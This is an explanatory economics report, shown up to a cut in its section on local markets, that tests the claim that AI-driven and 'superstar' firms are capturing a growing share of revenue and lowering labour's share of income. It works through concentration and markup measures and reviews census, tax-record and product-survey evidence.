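# Do AI-driven firms capture a growing share of revenue? How to judge the evidence

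## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

An AI-driven firm sells artificial intelligence or uses it in its own work. A common claim is that these firms are taking a growing share of the economy's sales and profits, and that their growth helps explain why workers receive a smaller share of income than they did a few decades ago. Before the current wave of AI, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument about large companies in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. Using US data ending in 2012, they argued that very productive "superstar" companies were taking over their industries and pulling down labour's share of income. The newer claim is mostly the same argument, with AI as the cause.

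Four separate claims are involved:

1. The largest firms make a growing share of their industries' sales (the concentration claim).
2. Those firms earn more profit on each sale than they used to (the profit claim).
3. Labour's share of income is falling because of those firms (the labour claim).
4. AI is the cause (the AI claim).

Each needs its own evidence, because a figure that supports one may be irrelevant to the others. Some popular figures are irrelevant to all of them. Axios' *Superstar companies dominate the stock market. For investors, that might be fine* (2026) reported that the most profitable third of listed US companies accounted for roughly two-thirds of total stock-market value, the highest share in a series that starts in 1963. Market value is the price investors put on a company's future profits, so it can double in a year when sales hardly change.

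### Sellers, users and older technology

"AI-driven firm" covers two kinds of business that earn their money in different ways. One kind, the AI seller, gets its revenue from selling chips, computing capacity, models or applications for AI. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) divide this supply into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data tools, models, and applications. They found that the largest listed AI companies earned 11% of the revenue of all listed US firms outside finance at the end of 2024, and that the share had been rising. That figure includes all of each company's revenue, even from Apple's phones and Amazon's online shop.

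An AI user is a firm in any industry that applies AI to its own work, such as a bank that screens payments for fraud. In a survey of senior corporate decision-makers by Baslandze and colleagues, published as a column by the Japanese research institute RIETI, most adopters rented their AI from upstream providers. The rent is a cost to the user and revenue to the seller. Sellers can therefore grow quickly even if their customers gain no advantage over competitors, and a user can overtake its competitors with cheaply rented AI. Some companies are both sellers and users. Frost and colleagues note that the American and Chinese giants often sell a layer to others and also build it for themselves.

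Babina (2026) points out in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that some datasets capture the invention of AI and others its use, that some cover what firms build and others what they buy, and that the choice of dataset can change a study's conclusion.

AI also has to be distinguished from older digital technology, meaning software, databases, e-commerce, cloud computing and industrial robots, because much of the research on concentration covers the years when companies were installing those. Machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, spread among firms during the 2010s. Use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, grew rapidly after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A study of warehouse software in the 1990s can suggest how a technology might favour large firms, but it is not evidence that AI has done so. Cloud computing is hard to classify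 because the same data centre may run a retailer's old stock database and a new language model.

### The measures, worked through for five firms

Suppose an industry consists of five firms with these yearly figures, in millions of dollars:

| Firm | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added | Pay and benefits | Cost of capital | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 200 | 90 | 40 | 70 |
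| B | 250 | 125 | 125 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 150 | 75 | 75 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 120 | 60 | 60 | 39 | 12 | 9 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 40 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| Industry | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 275 | 100 | 125 |

Sales are what customers pay the firm. Value added is sales minus the goods and services the firm buys from other firms, here $500 million for the industry. When economists add up the sales of different firms, they count a miller's flour twice, once in the miller's sales and again in the price of the baker's bread. If they add up value added instead, they count it only once.

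The labour share is workers' pay and benefits as a percentage of value added. It is 55% for the industry (275 divided by 500) and 45% for Firm A. Studies that lack figures for value added divide payroll by sales instead, which gives 27.5% for the industry. This ratio can mislead because it also depends on the cost of materials. If the price of materials rose and the five firms passed on exactly that increase to customers, payroll over sales would fall while the labour share stayed at 55%.

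Profit is what remains of value added after subtracting pay and the cost of capital, which includes wear on equipment and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The industry's profit is 12.5% of sales and Firm A's is 17.5%. Published profits are usually larger than profits defined this way because company accounts do not deduct the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere.

The markup is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. If every unit in the industry sells for $10 and one more unit costs Firm A $6.25 in materials and labour, Firm A's markup is 1.6. Firm B's marginal cost is $8, so its markup is 1.25. A high markup need not mean a high profit, because firms also have fixed costs. Firm A spends $40 million a year on staff and services that it would need at any level of output, such as the people who write its software. If that spending rose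 enough to eliminate its profit, its markup would still be 1.6. Marginal cost does not appear in company accounts, so economists have to estimate it.

Concentration is the degree to which an industry's sales go to its few largest firms. The four-firm share, or CR4, is the percentage of sales made by the four largest: 40 + 25 + 15 + 12, or 92%. CR20 is the same figure for the twenty largest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every firm, squaring each market share and adding the results:

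40² + 25² + 15² + 12² + 8² = 2,658

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If Firm A took five percentage points of the market from Firm B, CR4 would stay at 92%, because both are among the top four, but the HHI would rise by 200. The index approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market, and it reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), US competition authorities generally regard a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and as highly concentrated above that. ProMarket (2024) explains that some authors write market shares as fractions, so that the index runs from zero to one. On that scale, the five-firm industry has an index of 0.2658. The index is more intuitive when converted to an equivalent number of equal-sized firms, a reading that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial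 Intelligence*, credits to a 1969 paper by Adelman. Dividing 10,000 by 2,658 gives about 3.8, so this industry is as concentrated as one with 3.8 firms of equal size.

Firm A has the profile of what Autor and colleagues call a superstar firm. It has high productivity (an extra unit costs it less to make than it costs Firm B), a large market share, an above-average markup and a below-average labour share.

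### How the claims come apart

Small changes to the same industry can make each claim true while the others are false. If Firm B buys Firm C and runs it exactly as before, four firms remain, CR4 rises to 100% and the HHI rises to 3,408. Only the concentration claim is true in this case, because no price, wage or profit has changed.

The original five firms can also illustrate the profit claim. If interest rates fall until the cost of capital halves from $100 million to $50 million, profit rises from 12.5% to 17.5% of sales. Market shares don't change, and workers still get 55% of value added.

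The labour claim takes more care to test, because labour's share can fall in two ways that look almost identical in industry totals. In one, Firm A replaces $20 million of pay with machines that cost $20 million a year. The industry's labour share drops to 51%, and sales and profit do not change. In the other, customers shift $200 million of purchases to Firm A, the other four firms shrink in proportion, and each firm still pays workers the same percentage of its value added. The industry's labour share drops to 51.7%, although it has not fallen at any firm. Economists call this second process reallocation, meaning that an average changes because some firms grow relative to others. The superstar argument depends on reallocation, but national or industry totals do not show which process occurred, so a test of the labour claim needs figures for individual firms.

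The claim about AI needs a change for AI to explain, but AI could explain a rise in markups without explaining a rise in concentration. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, compared US industries by how much the share of their job advertisements asking for AI skills grew. From 2010 to 2018, industries where that share grew more also had larger increases in concentration and markups. From 2019 to 2025, the link with markups remained, but the link with concentration nearly disappeared. AI could also be raising concentration in an industry where measured concentration is flat, if new competitors are lowering it at the same time.

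The first three claims could also be true even if AI has little to do with them. The timing already suggests this in part. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, places the record low before the AI boom, and reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, that the economy's recent productivity gains also predate AI. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, agrees that labour's share was falling rapidly before AI but expects AI to speed up the decline. He argues that spending on data centres crowds out investment in housing and factories, and because data centres employ very few people for the capital they absorb, demand for labour falls and wages grow more slowly. This mechanism does not depend on superstar firms, so if Krugman is right, AI would lower labour's share even where the largest firms gained no ground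 on their competitors.

### Where the figures and the idea come from

Most of the US evidence comes from two sources. One is the Economic Census, in which the Census Bureau counts businesses with employees every five years, including private companies as well as those on the stock market. It records payroll and sales for each establishment (a single shop, office or plant) in the sectors it covers, but value added only in manufacturing, so many studies divide payroll by sales instead of by value added.

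Compustat is a commercial database of the accounts of companies listed on stock exchanges. It is updated more often and is more detailed than the census, but it leaves out private companies, and a listed company's accounts usually combine its business at home and abroad. The lack of private companies matters especially for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Frost and colleagues drew up their list of giants, so the 11% figure, which covers only listed companies, excludes them.

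The word "superstar" entered economics with Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars". *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, from the Minneapolis Fed, recounts that Rosen wanted to know why the best performers in fields from comedy to classical music earn so much more than the second rank when most of the audience can barely tell them apart. Part of his answer was that a recording or broadcast lets one performer serve a huge market at little extra cost, so a slight edge in quality can win most of the audience. *Scale without Mass*, by Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007), described something similar inside companies. When the pharmacy chain CVS found a better moment to check customers' insurance, it wrote the new routine into its software and had it running in more than 4,000 shops within a year. A firm that can copy its best practices this cheaply can grow without adding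 staff at the same pace. The 2007 paper also found that industries that relied heavily on information technology became more concentrated than others after 1996. Firms in those industries also changed rank more often, so the leaders did not always stay the same.

The link to wages came out of a debate in the 2010s. Economists had long treated labour's share of income as roughly constant, but by then it was clearly falling in many countries. Autor and colleagues review several explanations: cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led firms to replace workers with capital; trade and outsourcing, above all with China; and weaker unions and minimum wages. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017) added the superstar explanation in a working paper with the same title as their later article.

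This report begins with that hypothesis because it links concentration, profit and labour's share. It then tests the claims in order: whether sales are concentrating, whether leading firms earn more on each sale, and what can be inferred from the fall in labour's share. Next it considers causes, starting with digital technology in general and then turning to AI. For AI, it covers the evidence on users, both single firms and whole industries, and then sellers' revenue.

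## How the superstar-firm hypothesis works and how it was first tested

The superstar hypothesis links a firm's labour share to its markup. Autor and colleagues derive the link from a standard production function, in which a firm's output Y depends on its efficiency z, its labour L and its capital K:

Y = z × L^α × K^(1−α)

The exponent α is labour's weight in production. With a weight of 0.72, one per cent more labour yields 0.72% more output, and a firm that keeps its costs to a minimum spends 72% of them on labour. How much of its value added goes to workers then depends on the markup. A firm with a markup of 1.2 turns $100 of costs, including $72 of pay, into $120 of value added, so its labour share is 72 divided by 120, or 60%. A firm with a markup of 1.8 turns the same costs into $180, and its labour share is 40%. The general rule is:

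labour share = labour's weight in production ÷ markup

This simple version leaves out materials and fixed costs and assumes that all firms pay the going wage.

Suppose an industry has ten firms, nine ordinary ones with a markup of 1.2 and a star with a markup of 1.8. While the star makes 20% of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share is 56%:

20% × 40% + 80% × 60% = 56%

If the star grows until it makes 40% of value added, the sum becomes:

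40% × 40% + 60% × 60% = 52%

Labour has lost four percentage points through reallocation alone.

The example assumes that the larger firm has the higher markup. Most models of imperfect competition give that result, because customers usually become less sensitive to price as the price falls. A firm with low costs can therefore charge less than its competitors and still keep part of its cost advantage as profit. In the Cournot model, where firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to make, a firm's markup is η/(η − s). Here s is the firm's market share and η is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If η is 2, a firm's markup rises from 1.11 to 1.25 as its market share grows from 20% to 40%. Other models give every firm the same markup, but Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017), in *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, point out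 that large firms can still have lower labour shares. If every firm needs the same number of overhead staff, their pay is a smaller part of a large firm's value added.

In the formal model, sales move to the star because competition gets tougher, for example when markets open to trade or customers can compare products more easily. Firms with high costs then shrink or close, and the most efficient firms take over their sales. But tougher competition also forces each remaining firm to lower its markup, which raises its labour share. In the ten-firm industry, suppose that the star's markup drops to 1.6 and the ordinary firms' to 1.125 while the star doubles its share of value added. The labour share is then 45% at the star and 64% at the others, and the industry total is 56.4%, slightly higher than at the start.

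Which effect is larger depends on how unequal firms' productivity is. Economists often assume a Pareto distribution, in which a few firms are far more productive than the rest, and the two effects then cancel exactly. Labour's share falls only if productivity is more skewed than a Pareto distribution. Nobody can observe the underlying distribution, so only data can show whether superstar firms lower labour's share.

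### Seven predictions and the first one's test

Autor and colleagues tested five predictions in their 2017 working paper, and in the 2020 article they added two more, on productivity and markups. The full list is:

1. Sales become more concentrated in the largest firms of each industry.
2. Labour's share falls most in the industries where concentration rises most.
3. Much of the fall comes from reallocation between firms, and little from a fall at the average firm.
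4. This reallocation is greatest in the industries that concentrate most.
5. Concentrating industries have faster productivity growth.
6. The average markup rises more when large firms count for more in the average than it does at the typical firm.
7. The same patterns appear in other countries.

The authors found support for all seven, but some of the tests are much stronger than others. For the United States, they used Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012 on 676 industries, 388 of them in manufacturing. These industries belong to six sectors that make up about 80% of employment and GDP. The data for finance and for utilities and transport start in 1992.

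Sales became more concentrated in every sector. The table gives the average four-firm share at the start and end of the period, and the average five-year change in percentage points.

| Sector | CR4 at start | CR4 in 2012 | Five-year change in CR4 | Five-year change in CR20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 43% | +1.00 | +0.87 |
| Retail | 15% | 30% | +2.34 | +2.71 |
| Wholesale | 22% | 28% | +0.79 | +1.68 |
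| Services | 11% | 15% | +0.75 | +1.01 |
| Utilities and transport | 29% | 37% | +1.14 | +1.17 |
| Finance | 24% | 35% | +1.79 | +3.32 |

The columns do not match exactly because the levels come from Autor and colleagues' 2017 paper and the changes come from their 2020 article, which had fuller data for 2012. Retail stands out because its four-firm share doubled in thirty years. Manufacturing started as the most concentrated sector and changed much less.

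Two checks support the rise in concentration. The first was to add imports, which census figures leave out, because a US industry can look concentrated even if it faces many foreign competitors. With imports added to manufacturing sales, and each of six groups of exporting countries treated as one firm, concentration still rose at about the same pace. The second check was whether the leaders were conglomerates expanding into many industries, as Amazon has. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry also operated in 13 other industries on average, and by 2012 in fewer than nine. Most leaders had gained share in their main business while withdrawing from others.

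### Concentration and labour's share across industries

The second prediction is the one most often cited in support of the hypothesis. Autor and colleagues compared five-year changes in payroll's share of value added with five-year changes in CR4 across manufacturing industries, and estimated a coefficient of −0.148. If CR4 rose by ten percentage points more in one industry than in another, payroll's share typically fell by about 1.5 points more. The link was stronger for CR20, with a coefficient of −0.228. It remained when they counted benefits as well as payroll, adjusted for imports, adjusted for how much capital each industry used at the start, or allowed each industry its own long-run trend.

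The researchers had to use payroll over sales for the other five sectors. With this ratio, they estimated 36 coefficients, one for each combination of six sectors (including manufacturing), three measures of concentration, and changes over five or ten years. All 36 were negative, and 28 were statistically significant at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than one time in ten.

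The link also grew stronger over time. In manufacturing, Autor and colleagues found no significant relationship from 1982 to 1987. From 2007 to 2012, a one-percentage-point rise in CR20 went with a 0.4-point fall in payroll's share of value added.

These results are all correlations across industries, and a third factor could produce them. For example, if only large manufacturers could afford a new machine that replaces workers, the machine would both raise concentration and lower labour's share, even if markups played no part. Some of the link could also be arithmetic, because sales enter both measures. When a leading firm's sales jump for any reason and its payroll does not, CR4 rises and payroll over sales falls. Comparisons over ten years should be less sensitive to short-lived jumps. In manufacturing, the ten-year coefficients for payroll over sales on CR4 and CR20 are about half the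 size of the five-year ones and no longer significant. The ten-year link with payroll over value added holds up better, at −0.132 for CR4.

Outsourcing also distorts the ratio of payroll to sales. A retailer that hires a contractor to clean its shops cuts its own payroll while its sales stay the same, so the ratio falls even if labour's share of value added does not. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing industries that became more concentrated spent more on materials per worker, which is consistent with more outsourcing. They suspect that these industries also bought more services, but the census does not record those purchases directly. The results for retail, wholesale and services are therefore weaker evidence about labour's share than the results for manufacturing, even though those three sectors employ far more people.

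### Why the pattern disappears when concentration counts workers

The pattern disappears when concentration is measured by the share of an industry's workers at its largest firms. In manufacturing, the coefficients turn positive, and all but one are statistically insignificant. Autor and colleagues do not regard this as a problem. They argue that sales are the right measure because a superstar in their theory dominates the market for its product, and companies such as Google and Facebook reach a dominant position with relatively few employees. Employment concentration rose in all six sectors, but more slowly than sales concentration in finance, services and especially manufacturing.

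The ten-firm industry suggests that this answer is incomplete. If the star's share of value added doubles and its labour share stays at 40%, its payroll doubles too. Its share of the industry's payroll rises from 14% to 31%, and so does its share of workers if wages are equal across firms. Pure reallocation should therefore raise employment concentration along with sales concentration. If large firms gained sales without gaining many workers, their own labour shares must have fallen as they grew. The test is imperfect because an industry's largest employers may not have the largest sales, but it casts doubt on how much of the fall in the labour share came from firms with constant labour shares.

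### Dividing the fall between firms

To test the third prediction, Autor and colleagues used a decomposition, a formula that divides the change in a total into parts. They first wrote an industry's labour share as the sum of two terms. One is the simple average across firms, which gives every firm equal weight. The other, the size term, measures whether larger firms have lower labour shares than smaller ones. In the ten-firm industry, the simple average is 58%, because nine firms are at 60% and one is at 40%. The total is 56% at the start, so the size term is −2 points. After the star grows, the simple average is still 58% and the size term is −6 points, so the whole four-point fall counts as reallocation.

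Firms also enter and leave real industries, so the full version has separate terms for entry and exit. The table gives the results in percentage points from 1982 to 2012, except for utilities and transport and for finance, which start in 1992. All rows except the first use payroll divided by sales.

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Exit | Entry | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
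| Manufacturing (payroll over value added) | −2.93 | −13.15 | −5.14 | +5.15 | −16.07 |
| Manufacturing | −1.71 | −4.54 | −4.94 | +4.46 | −6.73 |
| Retail | +4.39 | −5.44 | −1.10 | +1.29 | −0.85 |
| Wholesale | +4.66 | −4.59 | −1.97 | +1.82 | −0.08 |
| Services | +1.73 | −0.76 | +1.57 | −2.30 | +0.23 |
| Utilities and transport | +0.37 | −3.25 | +0.36 | +0.69 | −1.83 |
| Finance | +4.92 | −0.75 | −2.89 | +1.98 | +3.25 |

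In manufacturing, reallocation accounts for about 13 of the 16 percentage points by which payroll's share of value added fell. With benefits added to payroll, it accounts for essentially the whole fall. Firms that closed and new firms both tended to have high labour shares, so closures lowered the overall share and new firms raised it by roughly the same amount. Most of the reallocation took place within industries, and only a small part was a shift from labour-intensive industries to others.

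Reallocation is negative in every row, as the hypothesis predicts. Outside manufacturing, however, there was little decline for it to explain, since payroll as a share of sales barely changed in wholesale, fell by less than one percentage point in retail, and rose in services and finance. Autor and colleagues warn that sales are hard to define in finance. They also note that the fall is clearer in the national accounts, where labour's share of value added fell between 1982 and 2012 in all these sectors except finance. But those figures are national totals, so they cannot confirm that reallocation caused the fall.

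The test of the fourth prediction compared each part of the decomposition with the change in CR20. Reallocation lowered labour's share more where concentration rose more, and this link was significant in all six sectors. The link between rising concentration and the change in labour's share at the average surviving firm was small and usually insignificant.

### How much of the fall concentration explains

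A strong correlation can still explain only a small part of a trend. Autor and colleagues used the regression coefficients to estimate how much the rise in CR20 alone would have reduced labour's share of sales. Outside finance, they predicted a fall of 0.97 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of 1.86, so rising concentration accounts for about half. In manufacturing, which had the largest fall and the best data, it accounts for only about a tenth over the whole period and roughly a third between 1997 and 2012.

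They also used markups to make an estimate for manufacturing only, where labour's share fell by about 40% of its initial level. If labour's weight in production stays constant, a rise in the average markup lowers labour's share by about the same percentage. One method of estimating markups gives a rise of 17%, enough to explain about two-fifths of the fall, while another gives 50%, more than enough to explain all of it. The authors call all of these figures "highly speculative". They think the markup estimate is probably too high, because labour's share enters some of the calculations, and the regression estimate may be too low, because concentration is a coarse measure of superstar firms.

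In manufacturing, reallocation explains most of the fall in the labour share in the decomposition, while rising concentration explains a tenth of it in the regressions. Both results can be true if sales moved towards firms with low labour shares that were not always the largest in their industry. The gap may also come from how the decomposition defines reallocation.

### Firms whose labour share fell as they grew

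Suppose ten identical firms each make 10% of an industry's value added and have a labour share of 60%. One of them launches a product so popular that it can raise its price. It grows to 40% of the industry's value added and its labour share falls to 40%, so the industry's labour share drops from 60% to 52%. The decomposition attributes two of those eight percentage points to the average firm and six to reallocation, even though no firm had a low labour share at the start. If the growing firm had kept its labour share at 60%, its growth would not have changed the industry's labour share.

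Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their reallocation term includes this combination of growth and falling labour share. When they tried other formulas that give more weight to changes inside large firms, they still found a large role for reallocation. But changes inside firms, mainly the larger ones, mattered more than under the original formula. Rising concentration also went with falling labour shares at the largest firms.

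*The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2021) uses census data on individual manufacturing plants to examine whether those whose share of value added grew already had low labour shares. Labour's share of manufacturing value added fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the labour share of the typical plant rose by more than three percentage points. Like Autor and colleagues, Kehrig and Vincent conclude that value added moved towards plants with low labour shares. By 2012, plants with labour shares below 32% produced half of all manufacturing value added.

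Kehrig and Vincent then tested three explanations for this shift. In a group of plants that operated throughout the period, the labour share fell 22 points, from 55% in 1982 to 33% in 2012. One explanation is that plants that were already large cut their labour shares. If so, the fall should still appear when each plant keeps its 1982 share of value added and only its labour share changes, but this calculation produces a fall of only four points. Another is that superstars with low labour shares simply outgrew the rest. If so, the fall should appear when each plant keeps its 1982 labour share and only its size changes, but this calculation produces a rise to 60%.

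The plants in that group produced only about a twelfth of manufacturing value added, so Kehrig and Vincent repeated the superstar calculation for all plants, including those that opened or closed during the period. The superstar effect then accounted for one point of the 19-point fall in the labour share. Most of the fall came from the remaining possibility, plants that gained value added while lowering their labour share. The results were similar when they combined plants into firms.

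Kehrig and Vincent also followed the fifth of plants with the lowest labour shares in each industry. These plants paid about the same wages as comparable plants but produced about 2.8 times as much value added per worker as the rest. Over the previous five years, their labour shares had fallen by about 18 points relative to others, almost entirely because value added had grown. Their relative wages and employment had hardly changed, which fits the lack of a link with employment concentration. A plant in this group had a nearly 60% chance of leaving it within five years, and its labour share typically recovered most of what it had lost. Kehrig and Vincent call such plants "shooting stars".

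Large US companies have become more likely to stay large. Autor and colleagues found that 82% of the 500 largest listed US companies by sales in 2015 had been on the list five years earlier, up from 66% in 2000. A company can stay large for decades while its labour share, or that of its plants, rises and falls.

Prices provide another test of the superstar model, in which the most productive firms have lower costs and charge lower prices. Kehrig and Vincent calculated each plant's prices for products with a measurable quantity and found that plants with low labour shares charged more than their competitors on average. They conclude that strong demand, such as for a popular brand or a new product, matters more than efficient production. The two accounts partly overlap, because Autor and colleagues also count better quality as an advantage of superstar firms, and customers pay more for quality.

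These findings rule out a simple version of the hypothesis for US manufacturing, in which firms with permanently low labour shares expand at the expense of others. They do not rule out the Cournot version, in which a firm's markup rises as its market share grows, which lowers its labour share. With a labour weight of 0.72, the labour share of the firm that grew from 20% to 40% of its market would fall from about 65% to 58%. Kehrig and Vincent's results also mean that researchers have to follow the same firms over time, because a list of today's large firms with low labour shares does not show how they reached that position. The results cover only manufacturing, and nobody can repeat them for retail or services with census data, because those data lack value added for these sectors.

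### Productivity, markups and other countries

The fifth prediction is meant to separate efficient superstars from firms that grow by shutting out competitors. In manufacturing, concentration rose more in industries with faster growth in patents per worker, value added per worker and total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. The correlations are weak, between 0.02 and 0.13, so growth in each measure accounts for less than 2% of the differences between industries in how much concentration rose. Outside manufacturing, the authors had only sales per worker, which can rise without a productivity gain if a firm raises prices or buys in more from suppliers.

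The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the slow growth of US productivity since the mid-2000s, because a shift of sales to the most productive firms should have made productivity grow faster. Autor and colleagues suggest that other firms may be learning from the leaders more slowly than before. They used patent citations to measure how quickly ideas spread. In industries where the share of citations arriving in the first five years fell by ten points, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points.

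For the sixth prediction, they estimated markups in manufacturing in four ways. By one method, the average markup, weighted by value added, rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012. The median firm's markup was flat or falling in some of the estimates. The model predicts this pattern if large firms with high markups drive the average. However, the size of the increase depends heavily on the method, a problem that a later section discusses.

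The international evidence is consistent with the US results but more limited. Between 2006 and 2011, industries where concentration rose more had larger falls in labour's share in 12 of the 14 European countries with data, but most of the coefficients were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Only ten countries had data for a full decade, and the link was significant in five of them. In six countries with suitable data on individual manufacturing firms, reallocation between firms contributed more to the fall in labour's share than changes at the average firm did. Those data cover only five years in each country. The analysis also uses the same kind of decomposition as the US results, so the same question arises about firms whose labour share falls as they grow.

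### What could have caused it

Autor and colleagues give several possible reasons for the rise of superstar firms. Globalisation and online price comparison may have made competition tougher. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, may have favoured companies such as Facebook and Uber. Software and other intangible capital may suit large firms because much of the cost is fixed. Walmart, for example, built systems to track its stock and deliveries that smaller retailers could hardly have afforded. Competition may instead have weakened, because of lax antitrust enforcement (examined in a later section) or because lobbying and other barriers keep competitors out.

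The evidence narrows this list only a little. Import competition is unlikely to be the main cause, because labour's share did not fall more in manufacturing industries that were more exposed to Chinese imports, and it also fell in sectors with little foreign trade. The authors doubt that barriers alone explain the pattern, because concentrating industries were also innovating faster. But they accept that a firm could first win its market with a better product and then use its position to keep others out, and their results do not rule this out. They describe their evidence as consistent with a technological cause but say it is not a definitive causal test.

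None of the data isolates AI, and the census figures do not identify which technologies a firm used. The closest available evidence comes from separating out high-tech industries, those with at least twice the average share of workers in technology occupations. The link between concentration and labour's share was almost twice as strong there as elsewhere, but an industry with many engineers and programmers could meet this definition without using any AI. The timing also limits what AI could explain. The US census data end in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, and nearly two-thirds of the fall in labour's share of manufacturing over the period studied had happened by 1997.

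## How to check whether sales are concentrating

The census data in the original superstar study end in 2012. The Census Bureau has since published figures for 2017 and 2022, and other researchers have measured concentration with tax records, consumer surveys and company accounts. Their results range from a steep rise in concentration to a fall. Most of the disagreement comes from six choices about what to measure: the whole economy or single industries, broad industries or narrow products, national or local markets, industries weighted equally or by sales, US output or everything US customers buy, and all firms or only publicly traded ones.

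### The whole economy or single industries

The longest series covers the whole US economy. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tables in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has grouped corporations by size since 1918. The 1% of corporations with the largest sales made 60% of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. Assets became even more concentrated, with the top 1% by assets holding 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018.

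The rise came earlier in some sectors than in others. The table gives the average share of corporate assets held by the top 1% in each of three decades.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Whole economy | 72% | 85% | 97% |

The trend toward concentration began before electronic computers, so AI cannot have started it. AI could still have sped it up, but a claim that it did needs evidence that concentration is rising faster than before. The top 1%'s share of sales grew by about a third of a percentage point a year between 1959 and 2018, so a gain of one point in three years would only match the earlier trend.

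Sales have also become more concentrated in other rich countries. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) uses official statistics from ten advanced market economies besides the United States and finds widespread increases in the concentration of sales, net income and capital over the past century. In the six countries with sales figures, including the United States, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of sales in the 1950s and about 80% in the 2010s. By 2020, their share was nearly 87% in Switzerland and about 73% in Germany, according to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), a summary of the same research. Because concentration rose in so many countries, a change in American law or antitrust enforcement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

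Employment has not become concentrated in the way sales have. Ma and colleagues found that the 1% of firms with the most employees accounted for roughly half of all employment throughout the twentieth century. The exception is retail and wholesale trade, where employment concentrated almost as much as sales did. Ma and colleagues suggest that large manufacturers expanded by automating, which was harder in shops and warehouses.

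A top-1% share can rise even if large firms' sales stay the same. Suppose 1,000 firms have total sales of $100 million. The ten largest, which make up the top 1%, sell $50 million, and the next ten sell $10 million. Then 1,000 people register companies that sell almost nothing. The top 1% now consists of twenty firms, and its share is 60% instead of 50%. This could easily have affected the US figures, because the number of corporations grew from 1.7 million in 1970 to 5.8 million in 2010.

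Kwon and colleagues deal with the problem in two ways. First, they calculate the top 1%'s sales as a share of the top 10%'s sales. New tiny firms enlarge both groups, but the ratio does not change if the sizes of large firms follow a Pareto distribution. Second, they measure the share of sales going to a fixed number of firms, such as the 5,000 largest in the country. In the example, the ten largest firms would stay at 50%. Both measures show the same long rise, so the growing number of small companies does not explain it.

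The concentration claim is about shares within industries, which the whole-economy series doesn't measure. If households spend less at restaurants and more on mobile phone contracts, large firms will gain a share of national sales even if neither industry becomes more concentrated. The IRS assigns all of a company's sales to the industry where it earns the most, while the Economic Census classifies each shop, plant or office separately, so the census gives a better picture of who sells what in a given industry.

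### Broad industries or narrow products

The Economic Census sorts businesses into several hundred industries with six-digit codes, its narrowest level. Even these can be very broad, and one code covers after-shave, mouthwash, sunscreen and hair dye, which do not compete with one another. Metal cans, glass bottles and plastic bottles have different codes, even though they compete as soft drink containers.

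*Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2023) avoids these codes by using a survey that asks about 25,000 US consumers a year which brands they buy. The main results cover 336 products and services, from chewing gum to car insurance, between 1994 and 2019. These markets were much more concentrated than census industries, but they became less concentrated over the period, with the median HHI falling from 2,362 to 2,045. When the same products were combined into 19 broad sectors, concentration rose.

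Both results can be true at once. Suppose customers spend $100 million on soap and $100 million on shampoo. Firm P has 60% of soap sales, and Firm Q has 60% of shampoo sales. In each market, a different smaller competitor has the rest. The HHI is 5,200 for each product and 2,600 for the two combined. Then P and Q start selling each other's product, and each ends up with 45% of each market. Each smaller competitor is left with 10% of its original market. The HHI for each product falls to 4,150, while the combined HHI rises to 4,100.

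Narrow markets are better for judging whether customers have alternatives. But the claim about AI-driven firms concerns revenue, and P and Q's joint share of combined sales has risen from 60% to 90%. A technology that helps large firms expand into neighbouring products could therefore increase their share of revenue while product markets become less concentrated.

The survey covers mainly what consumers buy, so it misses most of what businesses sell to each other, including AI chips and computing capacity. To check whether this gap explained their result, Benkard and colleagues picked out the census industries that matched their products. Concentration in those industries rose just as it did in the full census, so their result differs from the census result because of how they defined markets. They also compared the survey with detailed industry data on airlines and cars, and the levels and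 trends of concentration were close in the two sources.

### National or local markets

The soap example also works with two towns instead of two products. A chain that opens a branch in a town with one dominant shop can raise concentration nationally while lowering it in the town. For restaurants, supermarkets and hairdressers, the town is the relevant market because customers rarely travel far.

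In *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021) reported that between 1990 and 2014 the HHI rose at the national level in the US but fell in the average metropolitan area, county and ZIP code, with the fastest falls in the smallest areas. Industries with falling local concentration accounted for 72% of sales. The data came from the National Establishment Time Series (NETS), a commercial database of individual business locations.

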